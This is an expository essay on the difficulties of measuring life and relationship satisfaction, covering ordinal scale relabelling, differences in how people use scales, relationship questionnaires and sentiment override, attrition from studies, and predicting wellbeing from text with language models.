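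Other order effects are large. The economist Angus Deaton found in 2012 that Americans rated their lives much lower when Gallup asked them about politics first, and that this drop was far larger than the effect of the worst months of the financial crisis. So mood is probably a minor problem in big surveys, but a change in question order between two years can ruin the comparison.

The woman also needs a standard of comparison, and the question does not give her one. She might compare her life with her sister's, with her own five years ago, or with what she once hoped for. If she leaves her boyfriend and starts comparing herself with her single friends instead of her married ones, her rating could rise even if she feels no better.

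Finally she has to choose a number, using what economists call a reporting function, the rule that links a person's feelings to their answers. Some people use only a few round values, and Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that they tend to have less education and, to a lesser extent, lower incomes. Suppose a man who left school early feels like an 8 but only ever uses 0, 5 and 10, so he answers 10. Enough answers like his would make people with little schooling look more satisfied than they are. Barrington-Leigh argues that this helps explain why education seems to add little or nothing to life satisfaction after adjusting for income, and that the same problem has led researchers to underestimate the benefit of income.

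### An order without distances

Even if everyone had the same reporting function and followed it perfectly, their answers would only rank them by satisfaction. We would know that a person who answers 3 is more satisfied than one who answers 2, who is more satisfied than one who answers 1, but not whether the two differences are equally large.

Suppose everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answers 1 and half answers 3, so both groups average 2. But the labels 1, 2 and 3 are only a convention, and any three increasing numbers would record the same order.

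| Labels for the three answers | Average of A | Average of B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

The labels 1, 2, 4 are right if the step from the middle answer to the top one is twice as large as the step from the bottom answer to the middle one. The labels 0, 2, 3 are right if it is half as large. We could not tell which labels are right by surveying more people, because a million people in each group could give the same pattern of answers.

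One way to compare groups without relying on how the answers are numbered is to use medians (the answer of the person in the middle when everyone is lined up in order). If three people answer 1, 3 and 3, their median is the top answer whatever numbers are used as labels, as *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out. But medians can miss large changes: if most people answer 7 or 8, a policy could greatly improve the lives of everyone who answers 2 or 3 without changing the median.

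### Bond and Lang's argument

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) treat each survey answer as covering a range of happiness, so two people who both say "pretty happy" may differ a lot. With a three-answer question, a researcher who assumes nothing about these hidden differences can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, nobody in B chooses the highest, and the share of A choosing the highest is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle one. This pattern is very unusual. In the World Values Survey, none of the 1,300 Malaysians chose "not at all happy", but in every other country at least one person chose each answer, so no two countries could be ranked without further assumptions.

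Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. This works if the curves are equally wide. If they are not, stretching the scale can reverse the ranking. Suppose A has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Now replace each level of happiness h with e^(ch), which keeps everybody in the same order but makes steps near the top larger. The new average of a group with average μ and standard deviation σ is

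average = e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Stretching the top of the scale favours B, because its wider spread puts more people there. B overtakes A once c, the amount of stretch, is larger than 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1.2² − 1²), or about 0.45. At that point about 60 per cent of people would be less happy than average. That is a mild skew compared with American incomes, where 74 per cent of people are below the average, or wealth, where 80 per cent are. If the group with the higher average had the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale would also reverse the ranking. The ranking is certain to survive any stretching only if the two spreads are exactly equal, which a sample can never show.

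Bond and Lang could reverse all nine of the well-known findings they tested, including the Easterlin paradox, by changing the assumed distribution of happiness. When they assumed a bell curve, Nigeria was the fifth happiest of 59 countries. It came first when they stretched the top of the scale until happiness was as unequal as American wealth, and last when they stretched the bottom by the same amount. Under the bell curve, a one-point rise in unemployment hurt European happiness as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. A modest stretch of the top made the two equally harmful, and an equal stretch of the bottom raised the figure to 2.05.

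The direction in which a scale is stretched matters morally. Stretching the bottom gives more weight to changes in the lives of the least happy, which is why unemployment then looks worse. A researcher who assumes equal steps between points on the scale has also made a choice about whose gains matter most, much as Robbins warned, though that choice is easy to miss in a numbering scheme.

Ordered probit, a method many economists use to estimate the distances between answers instead of assuming they are equal, does not solve this problem. It assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve, and Fabian et al. (2024) show that if the answers do too, this assumption implies equal steps.

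### How extreme must the relabelling be?

Bond and Lang proved that some relabelling can reverse nearly any ranking. They did not show that people use scales in the way that a given reversal requires. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argued that people space the numbers roughly evenly, and that many reversals are therefore impossible or implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik also worked out a simple test, which the small example above can illustrate. Call the step from the lowest answer to the middle one g₁ and the step from the middle to the top g₂. Then

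average of A − average of B = g₁ × (difference in shares above the lowest answer) + g₂ × (difference in shares above the middle answer)

If everyone in group A gives the middle answer on a three-point scale, while half of group B gives the lowest answer and half the highest, the share above the lowest answer is 0.5 higher in A, and the share above the middle answer is 0.5 lower. Group A then has the higher average whenever g₁, the gap between the numbers assigned to the lowest and middle answers, is larger than g₂, the gap between those assigned to the middle and highest. The ranking can flip only because A has the larger share above one answer and the smaller share above the other. If A had the larger share above both, B could not come out ahead under any numbering that kept the answers in order. Similarly, a regression result keeps its sign under any such renumbering if it has the same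 sign at every cut in the scale.

When a result fails this test, it matters how uneven the steps would have to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper they revised in 2026, measure unevenness as

C = standard deviation of the steps ÷ the largest standard deviation the steps could have

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. For the labels 1, 2, 4, the steps are one-third and two-thirds of the range, and C is 0.33.

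They then asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their lives from 0 to 10. To show how they had understood the scale, people moved sliders along a line until the gaps between the sliders matched the gaps they had in mind. The sliders started in random places so that their positions did not suggest an answer. Average unevenness was between 0.15 and 0.20. About 36 per cent of those who passed the checks said they wanted perfectly equal steps, and very few went above 0.5. Other methods gave mostly similar figures. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which showed how much taller an 8 was than a 7.

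Kaiser and Lepinteur collected the data behind 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals and recalculated 28,522 estimates. If any relabelling was allowed, 60 per cent of the estimates could change direction. With a C of at most 0.20, 25 per cent could. Both figures make the problem look worse than it is, because four-fifths of the estimates were for background variables and never appeared in the papers, and many were close to zero. Among the estimates that the papers drew conclusions from and that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, almost none changed direction within the plausible range.

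Statistical significance was more fragile. About 85 per cent of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose their significance under plausible relabelling, while 95 per cent of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any relabelling.

The sizes of effects were the least secure, which matters to anyone weighing one good against another. Data on 1.2 million Americans implied that, with equal steps on the scale, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. Allowing unequal steps, up to a C of 0.20, gave a range of $186,000 to $312,000. No relabelling of the scale could reverse the direction of the effect. The British Treasury's price for a point of life satisfaction depends on ratios of this kind, as would any advice that a new job is worth the strain it puts on a marriage.

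*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that researchers should ask how close to equal a scale's steps are, rather than whether they are exactly equal. The steps on 0–10 scales seem to be fairly close. But people in the slider study may have reported what they know about numbers, which are evenly spaced, rather than how much better an 8 feels than a 7. The study also looked only at a 0–10 question. The General Social Survey offers three phrases instead of numbers, and people have no reason to think of those as evenly spaced. Bond and Lang's criticism is strongest for questions like that, which much of the early research relied on.

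### Whether scores predict what people do

Another way to test whether the numbers mean anything is to see what people do after giving them. Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. They compared how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job and health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next.

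In every country, people who gave lower scores were more likely to leave what they were rating. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports, for example, that workers in the study who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent chance of leaving it, and those who gave lower ratings had a higher chance.

Kaiser and Oswald also compared the single satisfaction score with a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The score predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons. For job changes in Britain, the R² was 0.044 with the score and 0.020 with the facts. For separations in Germany, it was 0.154 with the score and 0.151 with the facts. These margins are mostly small, and both models also adjusted for how often each person left jobs or partners in general, which accounts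 for part of the R². The models were not tested on new people. Still, a single answer did about as well as all these facts together, which would be hard to explain if people chose their numbers carelessly.

Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of leaving rose by roughly the same amount with each point of dissatisfaction, except for separations in Britain, where the line was clearly curved. They take the nearly straight lines as a sign that people use the scale evenly, with each point marking an equal change in feeling. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the data link the reported number to the action without measuring the feeling itself. If points near the top of the scale marked small differences in feeling, but people's readiness to leave was especially sensitive to feelings in that range, the two effects would cancel out and the line would still be straight. This would have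 to happen by coincidence in job after job and country after country, so equal steps are the simpler explanation, but the data don't rule out others.

A partner who rates their satisfaction 4 this year is more likely to leave than one who rates it 8, even if we don't know exactly how much the two differ in feeling.

### One person's seven and another's

So far we have assumed that people share a reporting function. Bond and Lang tested this assumption wherever their data allowed and rejected it every time. In European data, for example, the level of satisfaction at which people chose the top answer seemed to vary with age. Middle-aged people may be less happy than the young and old, as many studies report, or they may have higher standards for saying they are satisfied.

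To measure differences in how people use a scale, researchers need questions with the same true answer for everybody. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) calls these calibration questions. The researchers showed 3,358 American online workers shaded circles and asked how dark each one was from 0 to 100. They also asked about the curviness of lines, the size of regions on a map, and short descriptions of situations, such as having a good or poor memory. Everyone saw the same circles, so if one person's ratings were consistently higher than another's, the likely reason was how they used the scale.

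Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe most of these differences. The shift is how high a person's answers are in general, and the stretch is how widely they spread them:

answer = centre + shift + stretch × (common-scale value − centre)

Suppose the centre is 50 and two people both have a life satisfaction of 70 on the common scale. One has a shift of +5 and a stretch of 1.2, and answers 79. The other has a shift of −5 and a stretch of 0.8, and answers 61. They are equally satisfied, but their answers are 18 points apart.

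People who rated the circles and lines higher also tended to rate their own lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with wellbeing, so even a weak correlation suggests that people's habits in using number scales affect how they rate their lives. For the described situations the correlation was 0.39, which may be too high because people probably filled gaps in the descriptions with their own circumstances.

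Height is a good test of the correction because the true value is known. When people rated how tall they were from 0 to 100, a one-standard-deviation difference in actual height went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the rating. The correction raised this figure to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it raised the figure from 0.40 to 0.91.

Correcting wellbeing scores barely changed the links between life satisfaction and things such as income, marriage and unemployment. It did change several of the links with anxiety, because people differ more in how they use the middle of the scale, where the average anxiety answer lies. It also reduced the estimated spread of wellbeing across people (its variance) by more than half. About four-fifths of that drop came from removing random error in the answers and one-fifth from removing differences in scale use.

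The method works for groups but not for individuals. To correct one woman's score, a researcher would have to divide by her stretch, which 18 calibration questions measure only roughly. If her true stretch is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.4, her corrected score will be twice as far from the centre as it should be. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate averages and relationships across many people instead of correcting individual answers. A researcher couldn't guess her shift or stretch from demographic facts either, because these explained only about 7 per cent of the differences between people in shift and 14 per cent of those in stretch.

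A computer model that learns to predict life satisfaction scores is therefore partly learning to predict how people use numbers. It can't distinguish a cheerful person from someone who tends to give high scores unless its data separate the two. A chatbot told "I'd give my relationship a 6" has the same problem, but it could ask what would make the relationship a 7, and would learn more from the reply than from the number.

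### Adapting, or answering differently

Comparing a person's answers over time only partly avoids the problem, because her habits in using the scale can change. Benjamin and colleagues asked many of the same people the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 89 per cent of the variation in stretch persisted, but only 55 per cent of the variation in shift. People's use of the scale could change much more over years, especially after an important event.

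This creates a puzzle for research on hedonic adaptation, the idea that people drift back towards their earlier level of happiness after good and bad events. The best-known study, by Philip Brickman and two colleagues in 1978, compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The victims were clearly less happy, and the researchers had not surveyed anyone before their win or accident, yet people often cite the study as proof that neither good nor bad luck matters for long.

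German surveys that follow the same people over time show life satisfaction rising around a wedding and, on average, returning to its earlier level within a few years. It recovers much less after unemployment or severe disability. Researchers have usually assumed that any recovery in the ratings reflects a change in how people feel. Benjamin and colleagues, citing earlier work by Heather Lacey and others, point out that people may instead have changed how they use the scale.

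Suppose a man rates his life 7, then loses the use of his legs. He rates his life 4 a year later and 6 the year after that. The rise from 4 to 6 could have either of two causes. He may have adapted, learning to get around, seeing his friends again and feeling nearly as good as before. Or he may feel just as bad as he did when he answered 4, but have since spent months on a ward with people in a worse state than he is. His idea of a 0 has become bleaker, so he now gives a 6 to a life he used to call a 4.

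If he has adapted, his rehabilitation worked, but if only his scale has changed, he still needs help, and the improved score might lead his doctors to withdraw it. A change of scale can also hide an improvement. A woman who goes through couples therapy may come to expect more from her boyfriend, and rate the relationship lower although he treats her better. A randomised trial would not protect against this, because randomisation balances how the groups use the scale at the start, but the treatment can then change how people use it.

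Asking the paralysed man to rate his past again, as in Prati and Senik's work on the Easterlin paradox, could help to separate a change in his feelings from a change in how he uses the scale, but his memory of the first year may have changed as well. Calibration questions don't rely on memory. If researchers had asked him to rate the darkness of the same circles before and after the accident, and he rated them all higher the second time, they could subtract the increase from his later happiness rating. But the circles won't reveal a change in his idea of a terrible life if his idea of a dark circle has stayed the same. Descriptions of other people's lives might, but he may now read those differently too.

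A third possibility is that his priorities have changed. He used to care most about football and now cares most about his daughter. He uses the numbers as he did before, and he says 6 because his life really is going fairly well by what he now values. No calibration question would detect this change. Whether he is better off than a year ago then depends on whether his old priorities or his new ones should count.

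## Why relationship satisfaction is hard to measure

People report relationship satisfaction on the same kinds of scale as life satisfaction, so the same problems arise. Researchers must also decide what belongs in the score. A couple who agree about everything but feel little for each other may score higher or lower than a couple who adore each other but argue every week about money, depending partly on what the questionnaire asks.

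### What the questionnaires count

Researchers usually measure relationship satisfaction by asking several questions and adding up the answers. The most cited questionnaire is Graham Spanier's Dyadic Adjustment Scale, published in 1976. The Fetzer Institute's *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* describes the scale's 32 questions, which cover how much partners agree, how satisfied the respondent is, what the couple do together and whether they agree about affection. In one question, people rate how much they and their partner agree about family finances.

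The points in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's scoring guide, *Dyadic Adjustment Scale (DAS)*, add up to a maximum of 151, with 65 for general agreement and only 50 for satisfaction. Someone in an agreeable but cool couple might score 60 for agreement, 25 for satisfaction and 18 for everything else, while someone in an adoring couple might score 30, 45 and 28. Both would have a total of 103. Burgess and Cottrell rewarded agreement in much the same way in the 1930s.

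Robert Norton thought that researchers should measure the quality of a relationship separately from its possible causes. If a scale gives points for good communication, couples who communicate well will tend to score higher simply because of how the scale is built. His Quality of Marriage Index (1983) therefore uses six statements about the relationship as a whole, such as "My relationship with my partner is very stable". Susan Hendrick's Relationship Assessment Scale (1988) has seven questions, including "How much do you love your partner?" Even these short scales mix different things, since a stable relationship can be a bad one and people can love partners who make them miserable.

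Janette Funk and Ronald Rogge built the Couples Satisfaction Index in 2007 by giving 5,315 people eight existing questionnaires and 75 further questions, then keeping the questions that best distinguished levels of satisfaction. They also found that the Dyadic Adjustment Scale was imprecise for its length. The index has versions with 32, 16 and 4 questions. In *How Happy Are You With Your Relationship?*, Körner and Gauglitz (2026) tested a German translation of the four-question version, in which people rate how happy, rewarding and satisfying their relationship is, and whether it is "warm and comfortable".

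Random noise is not the main weakness of these questionnaires. In a 1993 study that the Fetzer Institute summarises, 158 people completed the Dyadic Adjustment Scale twice, about two weeks apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, so only about 13 per cent of the variation was noise.

It is less clear what the scores mean. The CORE Lab's *A Novel, Network-Based Approach to Assessing Romantic-Relationship Quality* (2024) sorted the 754 questions in 26 questionnaires into 25 topics and found an overlap index of 0.38, where 1 would mean that the questionnaires covered identical topics. Yet people who score high on one questionnaire tend to score high on others. *Time for a Measurement Check-Up* (Quinn-Nilas, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the Couples Satisfaction Index and the Dyadic Adjustment Scale.

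### One feeling behind many answers

Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* that people don't judge the qualities of a relationship separately. They gathered 29 questionnaires on satisfaction and closely related subjects, removed duplicates and simplified the wording, which left 206 statements about 27 supposedly separate qualities, including trust, commitment and communication. In January 2021, 2,000 Americans in relationships, chosen to match the census, rated how far they agreed with each statement. Their answers formed three clusters (positive statements, negative statements and statements about sex) instead of the 27 expected if people judged each quality separately.

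The researchers then used bifactor analysis, which separates what all the answers have in common from what only some of them share. School marks show the idea. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, which suggests a general factor. If marks in French and German go together even more closely than that, there may also be a specific factor for languages. In the same way, the analysis treats each answer about a relationship as

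answer = (general loading × Q) + (specific loadings × specific factors) + remainder

Q is the general factor, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a person's overall feeling about the relationship. A loading measures how strongly answers to a statement are related to a factor, and its square is the share of the differences between people's answers that the factor accounts for. "My sex life with my partner is fulfilling" had a loading of 0.71 on Q and 0.52 on the factor for sex, so Q accounted for about 50 per cent of the differences in answers to that statement and the sex factor for 27 per cent. Across all 206 statements, Q accounted for 73 per cent of what the answers had in common.

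In a second study in July 2022, the team doubled the list to 408 statements covering 34 of the field's most studied concepts. Each of 1,439 Americans rated a random half of them. The greater variety made separate factors more likely to appear, but Q accounted for 82 per cent of what the answers shared.

Q might only reflect a habit of describing everything favourably. To check, the team also asked people to rate their own looks, intelligence, athletic ability and general knowledge. The tendency to rate oneself highly correlated with Q at 0.34, so it explains a small part of Q. Q correlated more strongly with general wellbeing, at 0.61.

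The percentages are easy to misread because they leave out variation specific to single questions. In the first study, a one-factor model accounted for only 45 per cent of all the variation in answers. Q accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in people's total scores in that study but only 69 per cent in the second. Researchers ideally want at least 75 per cent before treating many questions as one measure.

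The item "When we have problems, my partner pushes, shoves, slaps, hits, or kicks me" had a loading of only 0.15 on Q, so Q accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in answers to it. This may be partly because violence is rare and partly because people respond differently to negative wording. Even so, a high satisfaction score is weak evidence that someone is safe.

### Predicting satisfaction with itself

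Kim and colleagues think Q mostly reflects sentiment override, the tendency to answer specific questions according to one's overall feeling. For example, a man asked how often his partner hugged him last week may have no idea, but say "often" because he is happy with her.

This matters because researchers routinely use one set of answers to predict another. Suppose a trust questionnaire and a satisfaction questionnaire each have a correlation of 0.8 with Q and share nothing else. The two will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so a model that predicts satisfaction from trust will have an R² of 0.41. It will probably pass an out-of-sample test too, because Q will affect new people's answers in the same way. But this isn't evidence that learning to trust a partner would make anyone more satisfied.

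The problem could affect much of the field, since 96 per cent of the 771 relationship studies in a review cited by Kim and colleagues used people's own reports. *Feeling loved versus being loving* (Halamová, 2026) compared 213 people whose scores indicated distress with 198 who were very satisfied. The groups differed more in how they rated their partners' behaviour towards them (by up to 2.64 standard deviations) than in how they rated their own behaviour. Feeling loved may matter more than being loving, but sentiment override would produce the same pattern if people's feelings colour their view of their partner more than their view of themselves. Leaving out people with middling scores also makes the differences between the groups look larger.

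Q may also arise because good qualities tend to occur together. A kind partner is probably kind in many ways, and kindness may build trust, commitment and a better sex life, so these qualities would go together even if everyone reported them accurately. Kim and colleagues questioned one partner on one occasion, so they could not compare the answers with what had happened. They favour sentiment override partly because earlier research found that even reports of concrete behaviour follow overall satisfaction.

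Their method may also have exaggerated Q. People rated over 200 similar statements in about 20 minutes, all on the same agreement scale, which could encourage uniform answers. The researchers acknowledge that the long list of relationship questions may have had this effect and that their results may not hold outside the United States.

Other researchers think questionnaires can make finer distinctions. *Development and Initial Validation of the Multidimensional Quality of Relationship Scale (M-QoRS)* reports a survey of 745 people in which the best model had a general factor and four specific ones, including communication. The general factor also supports Q, but it is unclear how much the specific factors add.

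Körner and Gauglitz concluded that satisfaction is distinct from the related qualities they measured. Its highest correlation was 0.76, with intimacy, and their test required a correlation below 0.88. However, noise in both questionnaires lowers the correlation between them. Dividing 0.76 by the square root of the product of the questionnaires' reliabilities, 0.89 and 0.88, gives about 0.86, which is only just below the limit.

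### Two partners, two scores

Even a perfect questionnaire would give each couple two scores, one from each partner. Child Trends' *Conceptualizing and Measuring Romantic Relationship Quality in Adulthood* (2023) notes that partners may judge the same relationship differently, and that men tend to rate relationships more favourably than women do. Körner and Gauglitz found that partners' satisfaction scores had a correlation of only 0.53 to 0.57 after accounting for the other measures in the study.

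Researchers therefore need a rule for combining the scores. *A randomized controlled trial of a 5-year marriage checkup booster session* counted a couple as distressed if either partner scored below 51.5 out of 81 on the Couples Satisfaction Index. Suppose the woman who is thinking of leaving her boyfriend scores 45 and he scores 75. Under this rule the couple are distressed, but their average of 60 is above the cutoff. Averaging lets his satisfaction make up for her unhappiness, and whether that is right is a moral question.

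### Who is left to answer

Unhappy couples tend to separate and drop out of relationship studies, so average satisfaction can appear to rise even when no couple has become happier. Suppose 100 couples have an average satisfaction of 7 out of 10, and the 20 least happy, who average 4, break up. The other 80 already averaged 7.75, so the study's average rises by 0.75.

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult reported in 1983 on 34 students in new relationships, who filled in questionnaires every 17 days. Ten of the relationships ended. Satisfaction grew among people who stayed and fell among those who left. Studies that require both partners to take part can also lose couples before the first result. Körner and Gauglitz dropped 128 people from one sample because their partners' data were missing, leaving 510. Partners who don't fill in a relationship questionnaire may well be less devoted than those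 who do.

Random assignment does not solve this, because some couples separate after they join a trial. A programme that helps unhappy people leave will raise average satisfaction among the couples who remain, while one that persuades them to stay may lower it.

Separation also helps explain why most scores bunch near the top. In one of Körner and Gauglitz's samples, the average answer to whether the relationship was warm and comfortable was 5.53 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The average was therefore only 0.6 standard deviations below the maximum, and anyone who had already chosen 6 could not report an improvement. Finer scales would help distinguish happy couples from very happy ones. But some of the bunching is real, and rewording the questions would not add couples who have separated to the sample.

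### When staying together is the worse result

Rusbult's investment model explains why stability is a poor substitute for satisfaction. In simplified form,

commitment = satisfaction + investment − alternatives

In the investment model of relationships, investment is what a person would lose by leaving, such as shared time and friends, and alternatives are how well they think another relationship could meet their needs. Suppose two women both rate their relationship 4 out of 10. One has her own flat and a good salary, while the other has a joint mortgage, two children and no income. Under the model, the second would probably be more likely to stay, though she is no happier.

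The MAST Center's *Adult Relationship Quality Data Tool* notes that many American relationship programmes aim to improve both quality and stability. These aims can conflict. Suppose 90 of 100 couples are still together after one programme, with an average satisfaction of 6, and 70 of 100 are still together after a second, with an average of 7.5. The second programme may have improved relationships, or its average may be higher only because more of its unhappy couples separated. To choose between the programmes, we also need to know how the people who separated are doing, but satisfaction ratings don't cover them because they no longer have a relationship to rate.

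Researchers can avoid automatically counting a break-up as a failure by asking everyone, whether together or apart, how satisfied they are with their lives. Levitt similarly asked people about their happiness whether or not they had left. These answers have the same problems as other life satisfaction scores. Researchers should also ask separately about violence, since the satisfaction score may not reflect it.

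### Observers, diaries and behaviour

Kim and colleagues recommend looking beyond people's judgements of their own relationships. One way is to use trained observers, who confirmed in Supporting Healthy Marriage that the couples who took the classes had improved slightly. But a filmed conversation is a tiny part of a marriage, and the results can depend on what the couple discusses. *Unraveling the Experience of Affection Across Marital and Friendship Interactions* found that wives who experienced more affection during a pleasant laboratory conversation were more satisfied with their marriage. There was no clear link for husbands, or for either spouse when the couple discussed a conflict.

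Diaries rely less on memory because people report on the day they have just had. *A bad day at work may leave you feeling less in love* (Dolan, 2026) describes a two-week study in which people felt less love, passion and closeness on days when they had more stress than usual outside the relationship. Someone who filled in a single questionnaire on the day their car broke down might therefore give a misleadingly low score. Averaging over many days would help, though diaries still depend on people's own accounts.

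When both partners keep a diary, researchers can compare their accounts. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *People tend to underestimate how much they get in the way*, reports on 106 couples who lived together and kept diaries for 14 days. On average, people judged accurately how much they helped with their partner's goals but underestimated how much they hindered them. People with overly positive views of themselves tended to have worse relationships. A questionnaire given to only one partner would not have revealed these misjudgments. Kim and colleagues consider whether diaries weaken Q a strong test of sentiment override, but nobody has yet shown whether they do.

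Behaviour is hard to use as a more objective measure because the most revealing acts are often rare or secret. Only 22 of 494 people in one of Körner and Gauglitz's samples admitted to having been unfaithful. They were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the rest, but the group was so small that the difference could have been due to chance. Everyday acts are easier to count but harder to interpret, since a couple who rarely argue may be content or may have given up on the relationship.

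Kim and colleagues suggest that plain facts, such as whether someone's parents divorced or whether they have a job, are less open to sentiment override, in which people's overall feelings about their relationship color their answers to specific questions. These facts can help predict satisfaction without measuring the same thing twice. They can't replace satisfaction as the outcome, because a person can have a job and married parents and still be unhappy with their partner.

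## Estimating wellbeing from text, phones and faces

Surveys are slow and expensive, and they miss people who don't answer. But people also post messages online, carry phones that log where they go, and talk in front of cameras. If these data showed how people felt, researchers could estimate wellbeing without asking them.

The usual method still relies on a questionnaire. Researchers collect data from a group of people, such as the words in their posts or how many hours their phones are at home, and ask them to rate their wellbeing. They train a model to predict the ratings from the data, then apply it to people who never answered the questionnaire.

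Such a model can correct some errors in the ratings but copies others. Each rating has roughly three parts:

rating = wellbeing + reporting habit + noise

Suppose 100 people with similar signals all have a true satisfaction of 6, but their answers vary randomly between 4 and 8. The model can't predict this variation from the signals, so it predicts about 6 for everyone, which is closer to the truth than many of their own answers.

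Reporting habits don't cancel out in this way if they are correlated with the signals the model uses. For example, Barrington-Leigh argues that rounding can inflate the scores of people with less schooling. If their spelling reflects their schooling, the model will predict scores that are too high for anyone who spells as they do. Testing the model on new people won't reveal the mistake, because their answers contain the same error.

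### Counting happy words

The simplest way to score text uses no training data on anyone's wellbeing. Researchers ask volunteers to rate single words from sad to happy, then give a text the average rating of its words. If "love" rates 8 and "traffic" rates 3, a text whose only rated words are three uses of "love" and one of "traffic" scores (3 × 8 + 3) ÷ 4 = 6.75. The Hedonometer, a University of Vermont website named after Edgeworth's imaginary instrument, has used a list of about 10,000 rated words called LabMT to chart the mood of Twitter day by day. The method does not test whether people who write "love" are happy.

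*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) scored over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 and compared the results with Gallup surveys in 1,208 US counties. Residents of counties whose tweets scored as happier on LabMT, a popular word list, tended to report lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.27. For LIWC, another popular word list, the correlation was −0.21.

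A few very common words caused most of the errors in LIWC's estimates. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of LIWC's count of positive words, and people tweeted them more in less happy, poorer counties. Some words on the negative list, such as "frustrating" and "weird", were more common in happier counties. Removing three words from LIWC changed its correlation with county happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. The researchers could identify the misleading words only because they had survey answers to compare them with.

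Models trained on the survey answers did much better, with correlations of up to 0.64. A model built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 worked almost as well for 2015 and 2016. However, an index of income and education had a correlation of 0.59 with county life satisfaction, and adjusting for these removed most of the link between language and wellbeing. To a large extent, the models were probably detecting how well-off each place was.

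Estimates for individuals are less accurate, because averaging across a county's residents evens out their individual differences. Among 2,321 Facebook users in the same study, even the trained models had correlations below 0.25 with people's own ratings. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, obtained similar results from the Facebook posts of 2,644 American workers. Their predictions of happiness had a correlation of 0.27 with the workers' own ratings, and accounted for about 7 per cent of the differences between people. Adding the posts to a prediction based on age, gender, income and education did not improve it.

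Longer texts can have the same weakness. In 1969, 11-year-olds in a British study wrote essays imagining their lives at 25. Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, used 7,226 of these children's essays to predict who would report symptoms of depression at 23. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person with symptoms a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best text model reached 0.67. Predictions from six facts about the child, including sex, father's social class and teachers' ratings of behaviour, reached 0.74, and adding the essays made no detectable difference. The text scores seem to have mostly repeated information already in the six facts.

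### Asking for words instead of numbers

Text predicts wellbeing far better when people are answering a question about it. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (Kjell, Sikström and colleagues, 2022), 608 people described in words how satisfied they were and how much harmony there was in their lives, then filled in standard questionnaires on both. A language model called BERT converted the words into numbers, and a regression used these to predict the questionnaire scores. The predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.80 for satisfaction and 0.85 for harmony.

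Kjell and colleagues compared these figures with the questionnaires' reliability and concluded that the figures approached the theoretical limit. That is true for harmony, where the R² of 0.72 was within the range of the questionnaire's reliability, 0.71 to 0.77. It is less true for satisfaction. The correlation of 0.80 is an R² of 0.64, and the questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.83, so a better model could still explain about another fifth of the variation in people's scores.

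Someone who writes "I'm very satisfied" has more or less answered the questionnaire, so the high correlations are not surprising. The study shows that people can answer in words instead of numbers, which lets them explain what matters to them. It doesn't show that a model could learn how satisfied they are from their shopping lists or emails.

*Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being* reports three later studies that used similar methods and found weaker correlations, from 0.16 to 0.63. OpenAI's GPT-4 achieved a correlation of 0.75 for life satisfaction but only 0.49 for autonomy, the sense of running one's own life, perhaps because people have fewer stock phrases for autonomy than for happiness.

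Accuracy drops when people talk about something other than their wellbeing. In *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of 111 people in Scotland who spent a minute or two describing a typical day in lockdown. The best correlation with the speakers' questionnaire scores was 0.44, which explains about 20 per cent of the variation in those scores. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.8, but that figure excludes the recordings with the least accurate predictions. Excluding these would improve almost any result, and it can't be done for new speakers, whose true scores are unknown. The models' average predictions ranged from 54 to 86, all below the speakers' actual average of 92.

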